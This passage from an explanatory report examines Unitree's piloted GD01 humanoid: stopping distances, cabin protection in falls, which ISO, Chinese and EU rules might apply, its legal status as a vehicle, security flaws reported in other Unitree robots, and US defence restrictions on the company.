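How long the robot takes to stop also determines how far away people must stay. Safety engineers multiply the stopping time by a standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and add an allowance for the sensor. Ding and colleagues put the G1's worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which gives 1.8 m before the allowance. If the GD01 needs 2 seconds because its legs swing more slowly, a person could walk 3.2 m towards it in that time. The machine could travel another 1.4 m while slowing down. Adding its own length, in case it falls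 at the end, puts the barrier about 7 m away, which is manageable in an exhibition hall but not on a pavement.

### What the cabin protects against

Stuff describes the GD01 as a humanoid with a roll cage where its torso should be. A racing car's roll cage protects the driver by keeping its shape while belts hold the driver inside. The GD01's metal-tube frame and belted seat could protect a pilot in the same way if the tubes can take the load and the pilot's head stays clear of them.

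The pilot's protection would depend on the direction of the fall. In a backward fall, the seat supports the pilot's back and head, provided the machine's arms stay out of the way. In a forward fall, the pilot hangs in the belts with the machine on top. A sideways fall throws the head and shoulders towards the tubes. The semi-open cabin also has gaps, so the pilot's arm could end up between the frame and the ground, or a falling concrete block could come in.

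Getting out could be hard as well. The machine weighs about 420 kg without the pilot, so a few helpers could not easily roll it over. It also carries a large battery, perhaps 7 kilowatt-hours by the earlier estimate, and damaged lithium-ion cells can catch fire. A buyer would want to know where the battery is and how quickly a pilot hanging in the belts can get out.

Notebookcheck took the dummy in the launch film as a sign that Unitree was not yet confident in the machine's safety. A series of filmed falls with an instrumented crash dummy would provide much more evidence about safety than footage of the machine walking.

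### Which safety standards apply

Safety standards are usually voluntary, but regulators, insurers and large customers often use them to judge whether a manufacturer has been careful. Several standards cover similar machines, but none fits the GD01.

| Rules | Status | A GD01 with a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Published, with a replacement on the way | Covered, as a robot that carries people |
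| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 | The 2024 draft sets no requirements for carrying people |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excluded |
| China's humanoid standard system | Released in February 2026 | Covered in principle, as a humanoid, but no specific test yet |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Very probably covered |

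The best match among safety standards is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). One of its three main categories is the "person carrier robot", which takes people to a destination and may have a cabin and a seat. The standard applies up to 20 km/h, four times the GD01's listed speed. It fits a machine used for personal transport better than one used to knock down walls for an audience, because it is for robots that improve people's quality of life.

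Under this standard, Unitree would first have to list the hazards, including unexpected ground conditions and foreseeable misuse. It would then have to reduce them, first by changing the design, then by adding protective equipment and finally by giving warnings. Making the GD01 lower or slower would therefore take priority over adding a cage, which would take priority over Unitree's request to use the robot safely. The standard also sets requirements for stopping, stability, battery charging, durability and manual controls.

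BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* says, for example, that a person carrier should check that its passenger is correctly seated before it moves, and stop where the passenger can get off safely. To follow this advice, the GD01 would need sensors in its seat and belts, and a better way for the pilot to get down than climbing its leg.

This coverage may soon end. The draft of the second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), extends the standard to service robots in general but contains no requirements for carrying people or for road traffic. In June 2026 the final version, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting formal approval. If ISO kept the draft's limits, the one standard that clearly fits a piloted GD01 will no longer cover the pilot. A separate ISO working draft, on safety requirements common to all kinds of robots, also excludes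 the transport of people.

ISO 25785-1, a planned standard with the working title *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would not cover the GD01. It is for machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, but it excludes robots that people ride, robots whose speed and direction are solely under a driver's control, and any use outside a workplace closed to the public. Removing the pilot would not bring the GD01 within its scope, because steering by remote control is also excluded. Unitree could still use the standard as a guide to testing the balance controller.

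The rules for humanoid robots still lack tests for falling. According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association, spent 18 months looking for gaps in these rules, and its report calls for new ways to test stability and fall behaviour.

### China's standards and the EU's new regulation

China released its first standard system for humanoid robots on 28 February 2026, ten weeks before the GD01's launch. *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (Tang, 2026) reports that 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on it. Its six parts include limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Wang Xingxing is a deputy chair of the committee responsible, according to Global Times.

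The system is a framework for the standards that China needs. Any limit on how a 500 kg robot may fall would have to come from an individual standard within it. Wang's seat on the committee gives him a chance to ask for rules on piloted machines, and he also has a stake in what those rules require.

The same committee led work on a platform, opened in Beijing in June, that tracks humanoid robots from manufacture to recycling. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a unique identity for each robot, with "ID cards" to follow. A record of repairs and falls would help anyone buying a second-hand GD01, but it would not show that the machine was safe when new.

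The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law that replaces a 2006 directive and applies directly in every member state (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). It starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Machines that reach the EU market before then fall under the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Unitree is not known to have delivered a GD01 anywhere, so the new rules would probably govern any European sale.

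Many of the regulation's requirements for ride-on machines are also in the directive. If a machine could tip over, it needs a structure that preserves enough space around the driver, unless the structure would make the danger worse. It also needs a seat that holds the driver in place, an effective way to stop, and a way to stay still when parked. The GD01's cage and belts seem meant to address the tipping hazard, but Unitree would have to show by tests or calculations that they work. To park, the GD01 would probably have to squat or lie down before switching off.

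The new regulation goes further on software, autonomy and cybersecurity, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with workplace risks. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess machines in which self-evolving software based on machine learning performs a safety function. Balance clearly matters for safety on the GD01, but it is unclear whether a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving. If it does not, Unitree might be able to carry out its own assessment.

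If the EU lists a standard as a way to show compliance, a machine that meets it is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. If the second edition of ISO 13482 has no rules for passengers, Unitree would not be able to rely on it for the most dangerous part of the design, and would have to show directly that this part meets the general requirements.

The date seems firm. A 2026 amendment changed parts of the regulation, but a Northern Ireland Assembly document on that amendment still gives 20 January 2027. In January, European manufacturers asked to delay only the cybersecurity provisions (CECIMO, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). They were concerned that authorities would interpret the requirements inconsistently.

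### A "civilian vehicle" without wheels

Unitree calls the GD01 a civilian vehicle, but it does not appear to be a motor vehicle under Chinese law. Article 119 of the Road Traffic Safety Law defines a motor vehicle as a wheeled vehicle (轮式车辆) that a power unit drives or tows on the road, for carrying people or goods or for special engineering work. The GD01 has a power unit and carries a person, but it has no wheels.

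The GD01 does not fit the law's other class, non-motor vehicles, either. This class covers vehicles powered by people or animals, along with electric bicycles, motorised wheelchairs for disabled people and similar vehicles that stay within national limits on speed, weight and size. The GD01 weighs more than six times the highest limit for an electric bicycle, which is 63 kg for models with lead-acid batteries.

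Li Hongzhi, the founder of a Beijing law firm, told Hu that the GD01 would be hard to classify as a motor vehicle and would face legal obstacles on roads. The wording of Article 119 supports him. A machine that is neither a motor vehicle nor a non-motor vehicle is still subject to the rules, but it has no class under which to get registration, number plates or compulsory insurance. Electric scooters have had the same problem in China, and police in Beijing and other cities fine people for riding them on the road.

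A local trial would be the most realistic way around this. In 2021 a test zone in Beijing allowed small driverless delivery vehicles onto public roads under the rules for non-motor vehicles. Those vehicles had an obvious commercial use and were low, light and stable. A city would need a strong reason to allow a 2.7 m machine that can fall on people.

The GD01 similarly falls outside the EU's approval rules for cars, which define a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a top speed above 25 km/h. It meets neither condition, so it is very probably covered by the Machinery Regulation, which excludes approved road vehicles because other laws cover them.

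Zhou Di, the science-ministry engineer who suggested theme parks and film sets, gave Hu a more practical objection. He said the GD01 differs greatly from ordinary vehicles in stability and emergency braking, so a malfunction or a surprise on the road could easily cause an accident. A simple estimate supports his point about braking. A car braking hard from 5 km/h stops in about 15 cm, while a GD01 that took 2 seconds to stop from that speed would travel about 1.4 m.

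Zhou also pointed out that no insurance policies exist for such a machine. Insurers set prices from records of past accidents and repairs, and the GD01 has no such records. An owner might still get a one-off policy for a single site, with conditions such as a fence, trained operators and nobody riding in the machine. Zhou thought the machine was unlikely to reach public roads at this stage.

Other rules could apply on private ground, such as a park that sells rides. Chinese regulations on large amusement rides cover those that carry passengers at 2 metres per second or faster, or at a height of 2 metres or more. The GD01's listed speed of 1.4 metres per second is below the first threshold, so whether the regulations cover it would depend on how inspectors measure the height of a moving seat.

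### Security flaws in other Unitree robots

In April 2025, security researchers reported that the Go1 robot dog contained what they called a backdoor, an undocumented way for outsiders to remotely reach the robot and possibly other devices on the same network. Unitree called it an unintentional vulnerability and said it had fixed it.

In September 2025, researchers also reported that someone nearby could take full control of several Unitree models, including the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and that an infected robot could infect others. They found that the G1 sent out sensor data without notifying its operator. Unitree had declined to comment by 29 September.

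Unitree has not said whether the GD01 uses any of the same software. Reusing it would save work, but Unitree may have written new communication software or fixed the flaws before building the machine.

The consequences would be more serious on the GD01 because a person sits in its cage. Campbell warns that a hacked humanoid could bring the dangers of cybercrime into homes, streets and factories. On the GD01, interrupting the balance controller for a second or so could be enough for an attacker to make the machine fall. An accidental fault in the radio link could have the same effect if the software handles it badly.

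Unitree could lower this risk by running the balance software on a separate computer that accepts only a few simple commands, such as speed and direction, and rejects anything outside safe limits. A switch in the cabin could disconnect the radio whenever a pilot is aboard. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has no rules for the GD01's passenger, but its sections on wireless controllers, on several controllers for one robot and on protection against unauthorised use would be relevant.

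### US restrictions and military use

In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Unitree to its list of Chinese companies it links to China's military. The listing mainly restricts the department's own purchases. Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it also may not buy their goods or services through other suppliers.

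This list therefore does not prevent an American theme park or collector from buying a GD01. Universities may be more hesitant, because many robotics laboratories receive defence funding and would not want to risk losing it. Research is Unitree's main market for humanoids, so the damage to the company's reputation could cost it more than the lost government sales.

Unitree said in May 2024 that it did not sell to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Two years earlier it had distanced itself from reports that Russian forces were using a Go1. It describes the GD01 as civilian, which is consistent with that position.

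Such statements cannot control what happens to a robot after a sale. In the same month as Unitree's statement about the Chinese army, The Guardian reported that a Go2 with a rifle on its back had appeared in a joint Chinese and Cambodian military exercise. The US Marine Corps fitted a rocket launcher to a Go1 during training in California in 2023. Both cases are consistent with Unitree selling only to civilians, since its robot dogs are cheap and easy to buy through someone else. A GD01, at 3.9 million yuan, would be much easier to trace. It would also be a poor weapon because it is tall, slow and open at the front, which would make a soldier inside it an easy target.

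Congress may go further than the Defense Department. Campbell reports that three US lawmakers introduced a bipartisan bill, the Guard Act, on 3 June 2026 to ban Chinese robots that the government considers a threat to national security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, singled out Unitree, accusing it of benefiting from "generous state subsidies" and threatening to bankrupt American competitors. A year earlier, his committee had asked three government bodies to investigate the company's alleged military ties.

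The bill is easily confused with a separate GUARD Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which concerns children's use of chatbots. As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of a vote on the robot bill. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if the bill became law, a ban would affect the GD01 only if the government decided that this machine, or Unitree's robots in general, posed a threat.
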